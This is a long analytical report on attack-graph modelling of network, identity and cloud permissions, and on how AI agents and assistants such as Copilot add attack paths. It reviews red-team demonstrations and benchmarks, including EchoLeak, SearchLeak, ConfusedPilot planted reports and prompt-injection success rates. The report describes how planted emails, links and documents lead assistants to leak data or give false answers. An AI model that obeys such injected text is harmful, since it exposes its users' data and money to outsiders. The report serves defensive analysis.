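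The team's test network had two machines behind a firewall. A detection system watched their traffic with the outside, but not the traffic between them. The intruder wanted full control of the database machine without setting off an alarm. Once the intruder controlled the other machine, attacks from there on the database machine would go undetected. A list of each machine's own faults would not have shown this path. The team pointed out that the undetected part of the graph shows where to add detection.

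The graph can also help a firm choose which steps to block. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Somesh Jha and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of security measures that stops every attack is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem. If each attack is a list of steps, the task is to find the fewest steps that include at least one from every list. Nobody knows a fast exact method for large cases, so they used a greedy method, which makes the best available choice at each turn and has a proven limit on how much larger than the minimum its answer can be. They also showed how to compute an intruder's chance of success from the chance that each step works.

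Graphs of whole-network states grow very quickly, since a network described by 20 yes-or-no facts has 2²⁰ possible states, or about a million. MulVAL, an open-source tool from 2005, avoids this by giving each fact its own node. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. An analyst supplies facts, such as "this web server has this known flaw", and rules, such as "if a user owns a file, and the file's owner may read it, then the user may read it". The software applies the rules to the facts, and each conclusion can serve as a condition for another rule. A rule applies only if all its conditions hold, but a conclusion needs only one rule that leads to it. Schneier's tree uses the same logic, but in MulVAL the software fills in the branches and different attacks can share them.

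### Identity graphs

An intruder with stolen credentials may not need to exploit a software flaw. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) studies identity snowball attacks, in which an intruder takes over one machine, uses the accounts of whoever is logged in there to take over more machines, and repeats the process.

Their graph has three kinds of node: machines, accounts and security groups. An edge means that one node can control another, and there are four kinds:

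- from a machine to an account that has logged in there
- from an account to a group it belongs to
- from an account to a machine it administers
- from a group to a machine its members administer

Every edge comes from an ordinary login or a permission that somebody granted, often for a good reason.

Dunagan and colleagues at Microsoft drew this graph for one organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. They found that an intruder who took over almost any machine could then take over many others. Their system looks for a small set of edges whose removal would split the graph into large separate parts. It proposes about 900 changes at a time, which an administrator accepts or rejects. It learns from these answers which changes would stop people doing their jobs, then makes new proposals.

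In one organisation's graph, the method cut by 96% the number of machines from which someone could launch a large-scale attack. The researchers didn't measure whether break-ins fell.

BloodHound, a widely used tool, made a similar graph practical for security testers. According to *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples* (Robbins, 2025), BloodHound's first version had only three kinds of node (users, computers and groups) and three kinds of edge. The design notes for BloodHound (2016) list the edges as administrator rights, group membership and logins, and add a fourth kind of node, the domain, which is a network under common administration.

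Edges in BloodHound point in the direction of access. An edge runs from a user to her group because she gains the group's permissions, but no edge runs back from the group to her. Robbins compares the graph to a map of one-way streets. The map can include closed roads, but the route-finder ignores them. For example, BloodHound records that Bob has an administrator role, but it adds an edge that the route-finder can use from Bob to an account only if the role and its scope would let him change that account.

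Robbins calls each such edge a prediction that the system will allow an action, and the prediction can be wrong. BloodHound's data collector couldn't read firewall rules at the time, so the graph might show that Bob can reach a machine even if a firewall blocks him.

### Toxic combinations in the cloud

Cloud security teams use the term "toxic combination" for faults that are minor alone but serious together. Suppose a firm has a public server that only displays brochures, so nobody worries about it. But the program on it can read the customer database, a permission that would matter little on an internal server. A tool that checks one setting at a time may rate both faults as low priority, while one that checks for the combination rates the pair as urgent.

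Kohler (2026), in *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier*, describes a longer chain on Amazon's cloud service, in which several policies combine to give developers access to the live system that no single policy grants. An account that builds software for developers has no permission to administer the live system, but it can change a small program that runs with a more powerful role. That role can take on another role, which releases software in a separate account, and from there the chain reaches the live system.

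Kohler argues that a single setting matters less to an intruder than the chain it belongs to. His company, SpecterOps, sells the commercial version of BloodHound and was launching its Amazon extension, which covers more than 20 resource types and over 150 relationship types. An attack path has an order, while a toxic combination can be just a set of conditions present in one place. A firm can usually break either by removing one part.

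| Model | What a node stands for | What an edge stands for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack tree (Schneier) | A goal or smaller goal | A way to achieve the goal above, alone or with others |
| Attack graph (Sheyner and colleagues) | A state of the whole network | One attack step |
| MulVAL | A fact, rule or conclusion | A condition that a rule needs, or a conclusion it gives |
| Heat-ray | A machine, account or group | Control of one by another |
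| BloodHound | A user, computer, group or other identity | Access that the system will probably allow |
| Cloud toxic combinations | A resource or identity, with its settings | Access or a network connection |

### What an AI agent adds to a graph

An AI agent has incoming edges from everyone who can instruct it, change its settings, or write text that it reads, and outgoing edges to everything its identity can read or change.

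If 200 staff can use an agent that opens four data collections, a security team has to add 204 edges to its graph: 200 from staff to the agent and 4 from the agent to the collections. These create 800 paths from staff to data collections. If the agent also reads a mailbox that accepts outside email, anyone who has the address also has a path to the collections.

Many of these paths give nobody anything new if the agent follows the intersection rule. They matter when the agent acts as somebody else.

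Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, describes a common combined failure path in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. An agent's maker can have it connect to other systems with the maker's own credentials. An employee with few permissions can then use the agent to reach sensitive data that the maker can open. Each setting looks reasonable in a review, because the employee should be able to use the agent and the maker needs the data for work.

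The graph shows the problem through an edge that means "acts as", from the agent to its maker. Shamir gives several variants:

- If the agent doesn't require users to sign in, the path starts from anyone who has the link.
- Someone who can edit the agent can change its instructions while it keeps using the maker's credentials.
- An agent may start an automated workflow, which starts another one with its own saved connections. The original user's identity may then play no part in deciding what the workflow can do.
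- A blueprint, the template that holds credentials for many of Microsoft's agents, has an edge to every agent made from it.

Datadog Security Labs explains that Microsoft built its agent identities by extending the way it already registers applications. This makes it easier to add the identities to an existing graph, as Shamir's extension does. A path can then run from an employee through an agent into the rest of the firm's cloud systems.

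The extension adds an "acts as" edge only when it can confirm that an agent doesn't act on behalf of its user. It leaves out several other relationships, such as who shares a saved connection, because the company can't yet collect that data reliably. Robbins accepted some false alarms from BloodHound's older edges, whereas Shamir's extension is more likely to miss real paths. Shamir doesn't report testing how many it finds or misses. The relationships he lists cover people who can use, own or administer an agent, but not a stranger whose email it reads, so a team that relied on them would miss paths that start with prompt injection.

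### Graphs of what agents can do and have done

*ATAG* includes paths that start with prompt injection. Gandhi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University extended MulVAL with facts about agents, such as which one takes the user's request, which pass messages to each other and which can reach the internet. They also built a database of known weaknesses in language models. Its 44 records came from three papers and the team's own attacks, and covered 37 model versions.

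The team tested the method on two applications that used GPT-4o-mini. One plans trips with three agents. The first picks out the destination, the second researches it and the third writes the itinerary. In the team's scenario, an attacker who can add text to the request gets the research agent to rely on a web page the attacker controls, and the itinerary sends the traveller to a place the attacker chose. The graph for this attack contains 12 facts, three rules and three conclusions, one about each agent. The other application reads and answers email, and its scenario ends in a data leak.

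These trials show that the method can represent attacks the team already knew about. The team wrote rules for these scenarios, so the trials provide little evidence about whether the software would find an attack nobody had thought of. The graph also treats each safeguard as either present or absent, so adding an input filter to the first travel agent would remove the only path. A real filter might stop some attempts and miss others.

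Gandhi and colleagues rank the paths by multiplying the success rates of their steps. One attack in their database has a recorded success rate of 64%, so a path of three steps at that rate would succeed 0.64³, or about 26%, of the time. The rates come from separate experiments, often on different models. If a model that follows one planted instruction is more likely to follow the next, as may be the case, the product underestimates the path's success rate.

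Other researchers graph what an agent has done. *AgentArmor* (2025) describes a defence that turns an agent's run into a graph of which data influenced which action, then checks the graph against security rules. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. The defence in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) compares two graphs. A model that sees only the user's request and the list of tools produces a graph of what the agent should be allowed to do. The other graph shows what the agent did, and the defence looks for tool calls or data sources that don't match. Both systems examine a single run, so they could catch an unexpected action, but they don't show a firm beforehand which permissions to cut.

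Language models are also starting to help draw attack graphs. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) lists *ATAG* alongside one system that turns reports on intruders' methods into formal plans and another that reads both the text and flowcharts in such reports.

SpecterOps now lets approved AI tools query a firm's BloodHound graph, Kohler reports. This should help analysts, but an intruder who compromised one of these tools could ask it for the shortest path to the customer database. Dunagan and colleagues limited their detailed study to one organisation because the data was so sensitive, calling it "a map for how to compromise these machines".

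### What the threat catalogues are for

A threat catalogue lists the kinds of attack that any firm might face. A security team can use it to check which kinds of edge are missing from the graph of its own firm's systems.

OWASP's Top 10 for agentic applications, released in December 2025, ranks risks to show teams what to look at first, and it places "identity and privilege abuse" third. According to Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI03* (2026), the entry covers attacks through an agent's inherited credentials, stored tokens and delegated permissions, and through trust between agents. It also covers agents that exceed their authority on their own. Adversa AI, which sells AI security services, says the ranking reflects how this risk limits the others, since an intruder who misleads an agent can do only as much as the agent's credentials allow.

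MITRE ATLAS, a framework from the US non-profit MITRE, sorts attacks on AI systems by tactic (what the intruder is trying to achieve) and technique (how). This gives investigators a common vocabulary, so two firms can tell whether they suffered the same kind of attack. Gandhi and colleagues point out that ATLAS doesn't specify which model versions a technique works on or the exact procedure for using it. They needed both for their graphs, so they built their own database and linked its records to the ATLAS and OWASP categories.

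MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, is a procedure for people designing an agent system. They divide the system into seven layers, from the underlying language model to the wider environment in which agents interact, and look for what could go wrong within each layer and between layers.

The program Research-agent uses one token for everyone who asks it questions. A team using OWASP's list would find this fault under identity and privilege abuse. After a break-in, investigators could use ATLAS to describe what the intruder did. A designer using MAESTRO might notice the shared token before anyone built the agent. Only a graph of the firm would show that the token opens the salary file and that 200 people can reach it.

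In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) generated 120 test scenarios for each of seven risk categories inspired by OWASP's work. They ran the tests on two applications, a restaurant receptionist and a team of agents that gives stock advice, each with four different language models. They report a privacy risk of 65% in the multi-agent setup. A language model scored each response against a checklist, so the 65% mostly reflects how many items the responses violated, not the share of attacks that succeeded. The researchers also replaced scenarios that got no worrying response from a cautious baseline agent, which probably raised the scores. Enkrypt AI, the company behind the paper, works in AI security.

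The team also looked for categories whose risks rise together, such as privacy and tool misuse, as a sign of faults that combine. With only eight combinations of application and model, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Seven categories make 21 pairs, so on average about one pair would be significant by chance even if none were related. With many more systems, the approach could show which faults tend to occur together.

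### A worked graph

At a hypothetical firm, an agent takes jobs from other programs and sends its answers to staff. An intruder who submits a job with a stolen token never sees the answer, so to steal data they need the agent to send it outside the firm.

Assume that the chance of a usable token leaking in a given year is 0.05. The chance that the token's account can use the agent is 0.4. The chance that the agent has surplus access to customer records, meaning access its job doesn't require, is 0.3, and the chance that it can send data out is 0.5. If these are independent, the chance of losing the records through the agent is:

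0.05 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.003

Of 10,000 firms like this one, 500 would have a usable leaked token, and in 200 of those the token's account could use the agent. In 60 of those 200, the agent would have more access than it needed, and in 30 of those 60 it could also send data out.

The intruder can also use the token to look for the records by hand, which succeeds with probability 0.01. Both routes need the same token, so the calculation first assumes that the token has leaked. Given a leak, the agent route succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06, and at least one route succeeds with probability 1 − (0.94 × 0.99) = 0.0694. Multiplying by the 0.05 chance of a leak gives a 0.00347 probability of loss. Without the agent, that probability would be 0.0005, so in this example the agent makes the loss about seven times as likely.

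The size of that increase depends on the assumption that the intruder can't read the answers. If the intruder could read them on a screen, the agent wouldn't need a way to send data out, and the figure for the agent route would double to 0.006.

The result also depends on assuming that surplus access and a way out occur independently, which gives a 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, chance that the agent has both. But someone in a hurry to get an agent working may switch on every permission at once. If the two faults occur together 0.25 of the time, though each is as common as before, the probability of the agent route rises to 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.005. Researchers would need to know how many agents have both faults, not only how many have each, to distinguish the two cases.

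The table compares possible fixes, returning to the assumption of independence.

| Situation | Through the agent | By hand | By either route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fix | 0.0030 | 0.0005 | 0.0035 |
| Halve the chance of a usable token | 0.0015 | 0.00025 | 0.0017 |
| Halve the chance of surplus access | 0.0015 | 0.0005 | 0.0020 |
| Cut surplus access from 0.3 to 0.03 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.0008 |
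| Halve the token's chance and cut surplus access to 0.03 | 0.00015 | 0.00025 | 0.0004 |

Halving the chance of a usable token is better than halving the chance of surplus access, because both routes need the token. Reducing surplus access is better only with the larger, tenfold cut. That cut may be realistic, since one administrator can narrow an agent's permissions, whereas reducing leaks depends on everyone who handles a token. But the model doesn't include costs, so the firm can't use it to decide which fix is better value.

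The best fix also depends on how likely the intruder is to succeed by hand. If that chance were above about 0.046 instead of 0.01, halving the chance of a usable token would help more than the tenfold cut in surplus access. A firm that keeps customer records in an open shared folder should therefore deal with the folder before focusing on the agent.

### What the models leave out

The probabilities in such a calculation are guesses. If each of the four in the agent route could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the true answer could be anywhere from about 0.0002 to 0.048, or between 2 and 480 losses among the 10,000 firms. Comparisons between fixes are more reliable, because an error in the chance of a leak changes every row of the table by the same factor. Errors in the other numbers can still change the order of the fixes, as the manual route shows.

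Permissions also change faster than most graphs are updated. Heat-ray assumed that logins from a short period, such as a week, would keep happening, a deliberately pessimistic approximation. Its data on administrator rights came from a system that checked machines only periodically, so it could miss recent changes.

Adversa AI gives an example of how an agent's permissions can grow. A firm sets up an agent to summarise support tickets and gives it access to email. Over the next five months, the firm connects it to customer records, chat, a database, cloud storage and the system that releases software. Nobody reviews these additions, and a graph of the agent's access drawn in the first month would show only one of the six systems.

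An agent's choices can also vary, so they are not fixed edges. An agent may refuse a request once and carry it out when someone words it differently. By contrast, BloodHound's prediction that Bob can change an account is based on access rules, which give the same result each time. The worked graph ignores this difference by assuming that the agent always does the job. If the agent complied half the time, the probability of the agent route would fall to 0.0015.

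A single compliance rate would also mislead if the intruder can try again. If an agent complies with 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the probability that it complies at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If it refuses for a reason that applies every time, the probability stays near 10% however often the intruder repeats the request. An analyst needs to know whether attempts are independent before assigning a probability to the edge.

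A cautious analyst can assume that the agent will do anything its permissions allow for anyone who can instruct it or write text it reads. The graph then shows the most an intruder could reach, but not how likely they are to reach it, which testers have to measure on real agents.

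## Experiments on AI tools that search and summarise

AI assistants that only read are simpler to test. A tester signs in to an ordinary account, asks the assistant for sensitive material and records the response. Security companies have run this test on Microsoft 365 Copilot since 2024, but few have also timed someone doing the same search without Copilot.

### From an employee's mailbox to the chief executive's

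In August 2026, the email security company Barracuda described a staged attack in *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat*. Its testers started with control of one employee's mailbox, which came with Copilot. They used Copilot to hide the sign-in alerts that might have warned the employee, to work out from old mail who ran the company, and to draft a message to the chief executive in the employee's style. The chief executive followed a link in the message, which let the testers take over a signed-in session without a second proof of identity.

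In the chief executive's mailbox, Copilot summarised the recent financial email within seconds. The summary included a payment of $247,500 that was awaiting final approval. Writing as the chief executive, the testers asked the finance team to change the recipient's bank details, and the team sent the testers the money. The testers also diverted the finance team's replies, so the chief executive never saw them.

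The testers gained more access because the chief executive trusted a message from a colleague, and the finance team then trusted one from the chief executive. Copilot wasn't responsible for either step, and intruders were exploiting that kind of trust long before AI assistants existed. The size of the theft depended on which payment was in the staged mailbox. Barracuda concludes that assistants don't create new privileges, and that the danger is how much faster and more effectively intruders can use the ones they already have.

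However, it doesn't measure that speed. The only time it reports is the "seconds" for the financial summary, with no total for the attack and no run without Copilot for comparison. Copilot might greatly shorten the intruder's own work but only slightly shorten the whole attack. Suppose an intruder working by hand spends three hours reading mail and one hour writing messages, then waits 20 hours for the chief executive and the finance team to respond. If Copilot cuts the four hours of work to ten minutes, the attack takes 20 hours and 10 minutes instead of 24 hours, or 16% less. The intruder would still spend far less time searching the mailbox, which matters if unusual searching triggers the firm's alarms.

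Barracuda also describes only one successful attack. With one success in one attempt, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Barracuda says its products would catch the attack, but it doesn't report a run with those products switched on. Daniel Avulov, a researcher on the team, drew a more modest conclusion in IDM's *Attackers Weaponise Copilot in Controlled Test*, saying that attack patterns remain the same and that defenders should use the monitoring data they already have to detect intruders quickly.

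Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity and a former Microsoft security architect, had demonstrated much of this two years earlier at the Black Hat security conference. Zenity's *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024) advertises the assistant as a way for someone already inside an account to search for sensitive data, extract it without creating logs and deceive colleagues. According to The Stack, Bargury's tool worked with the default settings of any organisation with Microsoft 365 Copilot. PaymentsJournal reports that someone with access to one email account could reach information such as salary data.

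Bargury compared Copilot with manual work, but only as an estimate and only for writing. He told Wired, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that a hacker would spend days on the right email to get someone to click, whereas an intruder with Copilot could generate hundreds in a few minutes. This compares one carefully written message with a large batch, and doesn't include how many people would click on either. Lazzaro (2024), in *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’*, points out that these were proofs of concept and not evidence that criminals were widely using Copilot this way.

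### Looking for planted credentials

GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, tested whether an agent would look for them without a special tool. Its researchers built a simulated code repository and planted nine credentials in it, some in current settings files and others in old versions or side copies of the code. They then pointed an agent at the repository using ARTEX, an open-source framework for AI security testing that real intruders have also used.

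Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* reports that the agent found eight of the nine credentials in every run where it investigated. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the researchers had asked only for a general assessment of the repository's security. It also recovered a key that the developer had deleted in the very next change, because a repository keeps its old versions. The model declined to use the credentials, so the test covers only its ability to find them.

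The phrase "where the agent investigated" excludes some runs, and the article doesn't give the number. If the agent investigated in only half of all runs, it found an average of four credentials across all runs, not eight. All the runs used the same repository, so they show that the agent was consistent there but not how it would perform on other code. The 6 to 13 seconds is the time until the search began, not the time the search took.

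The article doesn't compare the agent with a person or an ordinary scanner. A scanner that read every old version might have found all nine. The test is therefore better evidence of the agent's convenience than of its ability, since an intruder no longer needs a scanner. Of roughly 45 AI attack frameworks that GitGuardian counted, only four came with a scanner connected to the agent.

The agent here represents one that belongs to the intruder. A firm couldn't switch off such an agent, but the firm could search its own repositories before the agent did and cancel any credentials it found.

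### Facts scattered over many documents

Experimenters can more easily score whether an AI tool finds a planted password than whether it pieces together a secret that no single document contains. Researchers often call the second problem the mosaic effect, and database designers call it aggregation and inference.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tested whether an adversarial AI agent could infer private facts by combining information held by several other agents. For example, one agent's table might link customer numbers to names, while another's links the same numbers to products. Only the two tables together show who bought what. The adversarial agent asked the others for details that seemed harmless on their own, then joined the answers and inferred facts that none of the agents held.

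The researchers split the information so that the pieces would fit together. Their experiment shows that agents can combine such pieces, but it doesn't measure how many such sets of pieces a real firm's files contain. It does suggest that if a firm gives each department its own agent, every agent could follow its department's rules and their combined answers could still reveal a secret.

Real clues are usually less exact than matching customer numbers. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) gives the example of someone who posts a screenshot of an acceptance email from an academic conference, with the personal details hidden, and says it is their first paper. Another of their posts mentions good food near campus, and the site displays the city. An agent that checks both posts against the conference's public list of accepted papers may be able to identify the person.

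*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tested this kind of identification on classic cases from privacy research, purpose-built tests and records of conversations between people and AI systems. Agents could reconstruct identities by combining weak clues with other information. The paper argues that agents weaken the practical barrier that used to limit such work. This supports the view that an assistant can do harm by reducing the effort required, even when everything it reads was already available. Safeguards that suppress this linking reduced the risk but could make the agents worse at legitimate tasks.

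A firm's own research agent can leak secrets through its web searches. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) tested agents on questions that required both a company's private documents and the public web, and assumed an adversary who could see only the agents' searches. The agents, built on six open-source models, frequently revealed company information in those searches. Training them only to answer better made the leaks worse, so the researchers also trained them with a penalty for searches that revealed more.

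Suppose a firm's agent reads the internal records on Project Heron, a secret plan to buy a factory in Leeds, and then looks up planning rules for Leeds, factory valuations there and the plant's current owner. Someone who saw those searches could guess the plan without any of the firm's credentials. Limiting each employee's permissions wouldn't help, because the agent and its user are both allowed to read the records.

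These studies are better evidence than the company demonstrations that models can connect separate facts, because the researchers designed tests for that ability. But the tests don't start from a stolen office login, so they can't show how often an intruder using Ruth's assistant would discover something like Heron.

### Searches that ignore or outlast permissions

In the experiments described so far, the assistants read only material that their users could open. Lazzaro's article reports that Bargury also got Copilot to give out information the user had no permission to view, which would be a more serious fault. Other accounts of the work are narrower. PaymentsJournal says he reached salary data without triggering Microsoft's protections, and Zenity refers to getting round controls that focus on files and data. A firm may restrict what users can do with files they are allowed to open, for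 example by banning copying, and getting past such a rule doesn't give access to a new file. The narrower reading fits better with Microsoft's rule that Copilot works within its user's permissions.

Other systems can break that rule by checking permissions too late. A common design fetches the passages that best match a question and only then checks whether the user may see them. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting such systems, cites a 2026 study by Namboothiri in which this design exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of basic test queries.

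Rates this high are unsurprising when a user is allowed to read only part of a collection. If a system fetches ten independent passages and the user is allowed to read 80% of the collection, the chance that at least one passage is off limits is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. For a user allowed to read 99%, it falls to about 10%. The 86.1% therefore can't be applied to an office with different permissions. Checking permissions before the search avoids the problem, because the system never fetches the forbidden passages.

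An assistant can also search correctly and still answer from an outdated copy. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested Microsoft 365 Copilot in an invented clothing company whose staff shared files through SharePoint. Copilot searches a copy of the files, called an index, which Microsoft updates periodically. After a saleswoman deleted a false sales report, Copilot kept using its figures for a while and gave a link that no longer worked. The researchers describe the same weakness with confidential files. If someone shares one by mistake and quickly withdraws it, the index may already contain a copy.

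This is a timing fault and doesn't show that Copilot ignored file permissions in general. It matters after a break-in because a firm that deletes an exposed file may assume that the assistant can no longer quote it. The test is two years old, and Microsoft may have changed how the index works since then.

The rest of *ConfusedPilot* deals with false answers. The saleswoman wrote a report with invented figures and put it where her director's Copilot could read it. At first Copilot showed the director both the real and the false report, with links, so he could have noticed the contradiction. After she added text addressed to Copilot, it used only her report. In another version Copilot also left out the link to her report, so the director couldn't check who had written it. She needed no access to the director's files.

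RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested an attack by a dishonest employee who used her own account, not a stolen login. An intruder signed in as Ruth could probably plant a report in the same way, since Copilot would have no sign that someone else had written it.

### Borrowing the assistant from outside

An outsider may not need a login. In 2024 Bargury showed that someone could email a company false bank details for one of its trusted partners. Lazzaro explains that an employee who later asked Copilot for the partner's details might get the false ones and send money to the wrong account. Bargury told Schwartz (2024), in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, that his team had found ten separate security mechanisms that Microsoft had already built into Copilot to check inputs, outputs and many of the steps between.

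EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an intruder steal data, whereas the bank-details attack changed an answer. Aim Security found the flaw and reported it privately in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an intruder who has no account at the victim's firm and can only send an employee an email. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot may fetch the email along with internal files, follow the instructions in it and send internal data to the intruder, without the employee clicking on anything.

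The attack succeeded because Microsoft's filter for planted instructions missed the email, Copilot mixed outside mail with internal documents, the check on its answers had gaps, and a trusted Microsoft service could pass data to an outside address. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said it knew of no customers attacked through the flaw. Reddy and Gujral add that the changes reportedly let firms restrict Copilot's use of outside messages, which closes off a source of attacks but makes the assistant less useful.

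They also call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing data theft from an AI product in use. That is debatable, since Zenity's 2024 summary already mentions data theft through other users' Copilot sessions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

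The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. A planted email could lead it to send inbox data to an outsider. Because the data left from the service's own computers, a firm that monitored its employees' browsers and laptops could miss the theft. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed by early August, with no evidence of a public campaign against real victims.

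The missing comparison matters much less in these cases. In Barracuda's test, a patient intruder could have read the mailbox by hand, but an ordinary email can't read anyone's files, so in EchoLeak the assistant provided all of the access. A single working demonstration shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

A year later, the security company Varonis found a similar path in the search feature of Copilot's business version. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains that the victim had to click once on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The attack needed three faults together: Copilot treated text in the link as an instruction, the page briefly displayed the answer before a safety check had finished, and a trusted Microsoft service could carry data outside. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has fixed it.

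Taler says that an intruder could reach anything the victim could, including mail, meeting notes and company files. The example attack took only the title of one email, but that title contained a security code. Someone who already had Ruth's password could use such a code as the second proof of identity, provided that the service sent its codes by email and this one hadn't expired. An assistant that can only read may therefore give an intruder the missing part of a login.

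In both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, Copilot followed instructions in an outsider's text, a check on its answers had a gap, and data could leave through a trusted Microsoft service. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, and a year later researchers found SearchLeak, which relied on the same kinds of fault.

### Comparing an intruder with and without the assistant

The demonstrations differ in how much they show about what the AI added. In the table, "none given" means the published account gives no such figure or comparison.

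| Demonstration | Whose AI | Access at the start | What it reached | Time reported | Comparison without the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barracuda | Victim's | One employee's mailbox | Chief executive's mailbox and a staged $247,500 payment | Seconds for one summary | None given |
| Bargury's 2024 work | Victim's | One email account, in several of the attacks | Salary data and emails in the owner's style | Minutes for hundreds of emails, by estimate | Days for one email, by estimate |
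| GitGuardian's test | Intruder's | A simulated code repository | Eight of nine credentials | 6 to 13 seconds before searching began | None given |
| SearchLeak | Victim's | No account, one click by the victim | An email title containing a security code | None given | Not needed to show new access |

The companies behind all four demonstrations sell security products or services, so they have a reason to publish the attacks that worked. That doesn't make the demonstrations false. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, for example, which it would be unlikely to do if the flaw weren't real. But readers can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many attempts failed.

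Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* (2026) describes how intruders look for data without an assistant but gives no timings. They browse folders with promising names and search the mail for words such as "confidential", and each folder or document they open leaves a record. With Copilot, a few questions replace dozens of these records, so alarms triggered by opened files may not go off. Varonis argues that an intruder might never find a board presentation buried three folders deep, even with scripts, and that Copilot would find it in seconds. Varonis sells software that removes excess permissions, so it benefits if readers believe this.

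Vectra AI's 2024 work came closer to a fair comparison because it compared Copilot with Microsoft's own search boxes, and it found that Copilot wasn't always better. A firm that relied only on Barracuda's demonstration might not realise that an intruder could still use those search boxes if the assistant were removed.

A controlled experiment could give two groups of testers the same staged account and the same sensitive files to find. One group would use the assistant and the other the ordinary search box. Suppose 50% of testers would find the files within an hour using the search box, and 80% using the assistant. The researchers would need about 39 testers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Smaller groups would be enough if the assistant helped more.

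The testers should include both beginners and experienced intruders, because the assistant probably helps most when someone doesn't know what to search for. The researchers should also record when the firm's alarms would have gone off, since an assistant that is no faster than a search box may still be less likely to trigger them. A third group could copy the files and search them with a private model. If this group did as well as the one using the firm's assistant, switching the assistant off would do little to protect the firm unless the firm could also detect the copying.

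## Experiments on AI tools that act

The harm an intruder can do through an AI agent depends on how often the agent follows the intruder's instructions and on what its permissions allow it to do. Most experiments measure only how often the agent follows the instructions.

### How a hijacking benchmark works

Most of these measurements come from benchmarks for prompt injection. The tester gives an agent an ordinary job and some simulated tools, such as a bank account and an inbox. The tester also plants text in material the agent will read during the job. This text asks for something the user never requested. After each run, a program or a second language model checks whether the agent did what the text asked. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which it did.

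An attack's success rate depends on what the tester counts. Suppose a tester has Ruth's agent pay the month's invoices 200 times, and one invoice contains an instruction to transfer money to a stranger. The agent opens that invoice in 150 runs, starts to follow the instruction in 12 and completes the transfer in 6. The success rate is 3% of all runs, or 4% of the runs in which the agent read the instruction. If starting to follow the instruction counts as success, the rate is 8% of the runs in which the agent read it.

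Published benchmarks differ in the same ways. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) counts only cases in which the agent reached the planted text. WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, reports separately how often attacks divert the agent and how often they achieve the attacker's full goal. According to *AgentDrift* (2026), WASP's attacks diverted agents in 17% to 86% of cases but achieved the full goal in at most 16%. Some agents may have been unable to finish the attacker's task, in which case more capable models would lose that protection.

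The measured compromise rate also depends on the scoring method. In *INFUSE* (2026), a language model acting as judge counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while a simpler automatic check counted 15.4%.

### Rates for current models

Developers publish test results for a new model in an accompanying document called a system card. For its Claude Opus 5 card in July 2026, Anthropic used a benchmark it had built with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. TechFeed reports that the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and covers coding, using tools and operating a graphical screen.

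Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers using prompt injection succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

*On Task, Off Track* also tested Opus 5 and Sol, using two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. In one set of attacks, the attacker's goal was fixed in advance. In another, the goal was close to the user's task but gave an incorrect result. For example, if Ruth asked for the cheapest quotation, the attack might lead the agent to choose a more expensive one.

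| Test | Sol, one attempt | Sol, repeated attempts | Opus 5, one attempt | Opus 5, repeated attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% (15) | 0.2% | 2.0% (15) |
| AgentDojo, fixed goal | 0.8% | 2.3% (3) | 0.7% | 1.5% (3) |
| AgentDojo, goal close to the task | 13.7% | 32.4% (3) | 3.4% | 7.5% (3) |
| AgentDyn, fixed goal | 1.1% | 2.1% (3) | 0.0% | 0.0% (3) |
| AgentDyn, goal close to the task | 14.4% | 32.0% (3) | 6.2% | 16.5% (3) |

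Sol and Opus 5 looked equally safe on AgentDojo when the attacker's goal was fixed. When the goal was close to the task, an attacker was four times as likely to succeed on the first attempt against Sol as against Opus 5, but most of the extra successes were wrong results that did no obvious harm. When the goal was both close to the task and harmful, the first-attempt success rates on AgentDojo fell to 2.1% for Sol and 1.4% for Opus 5.

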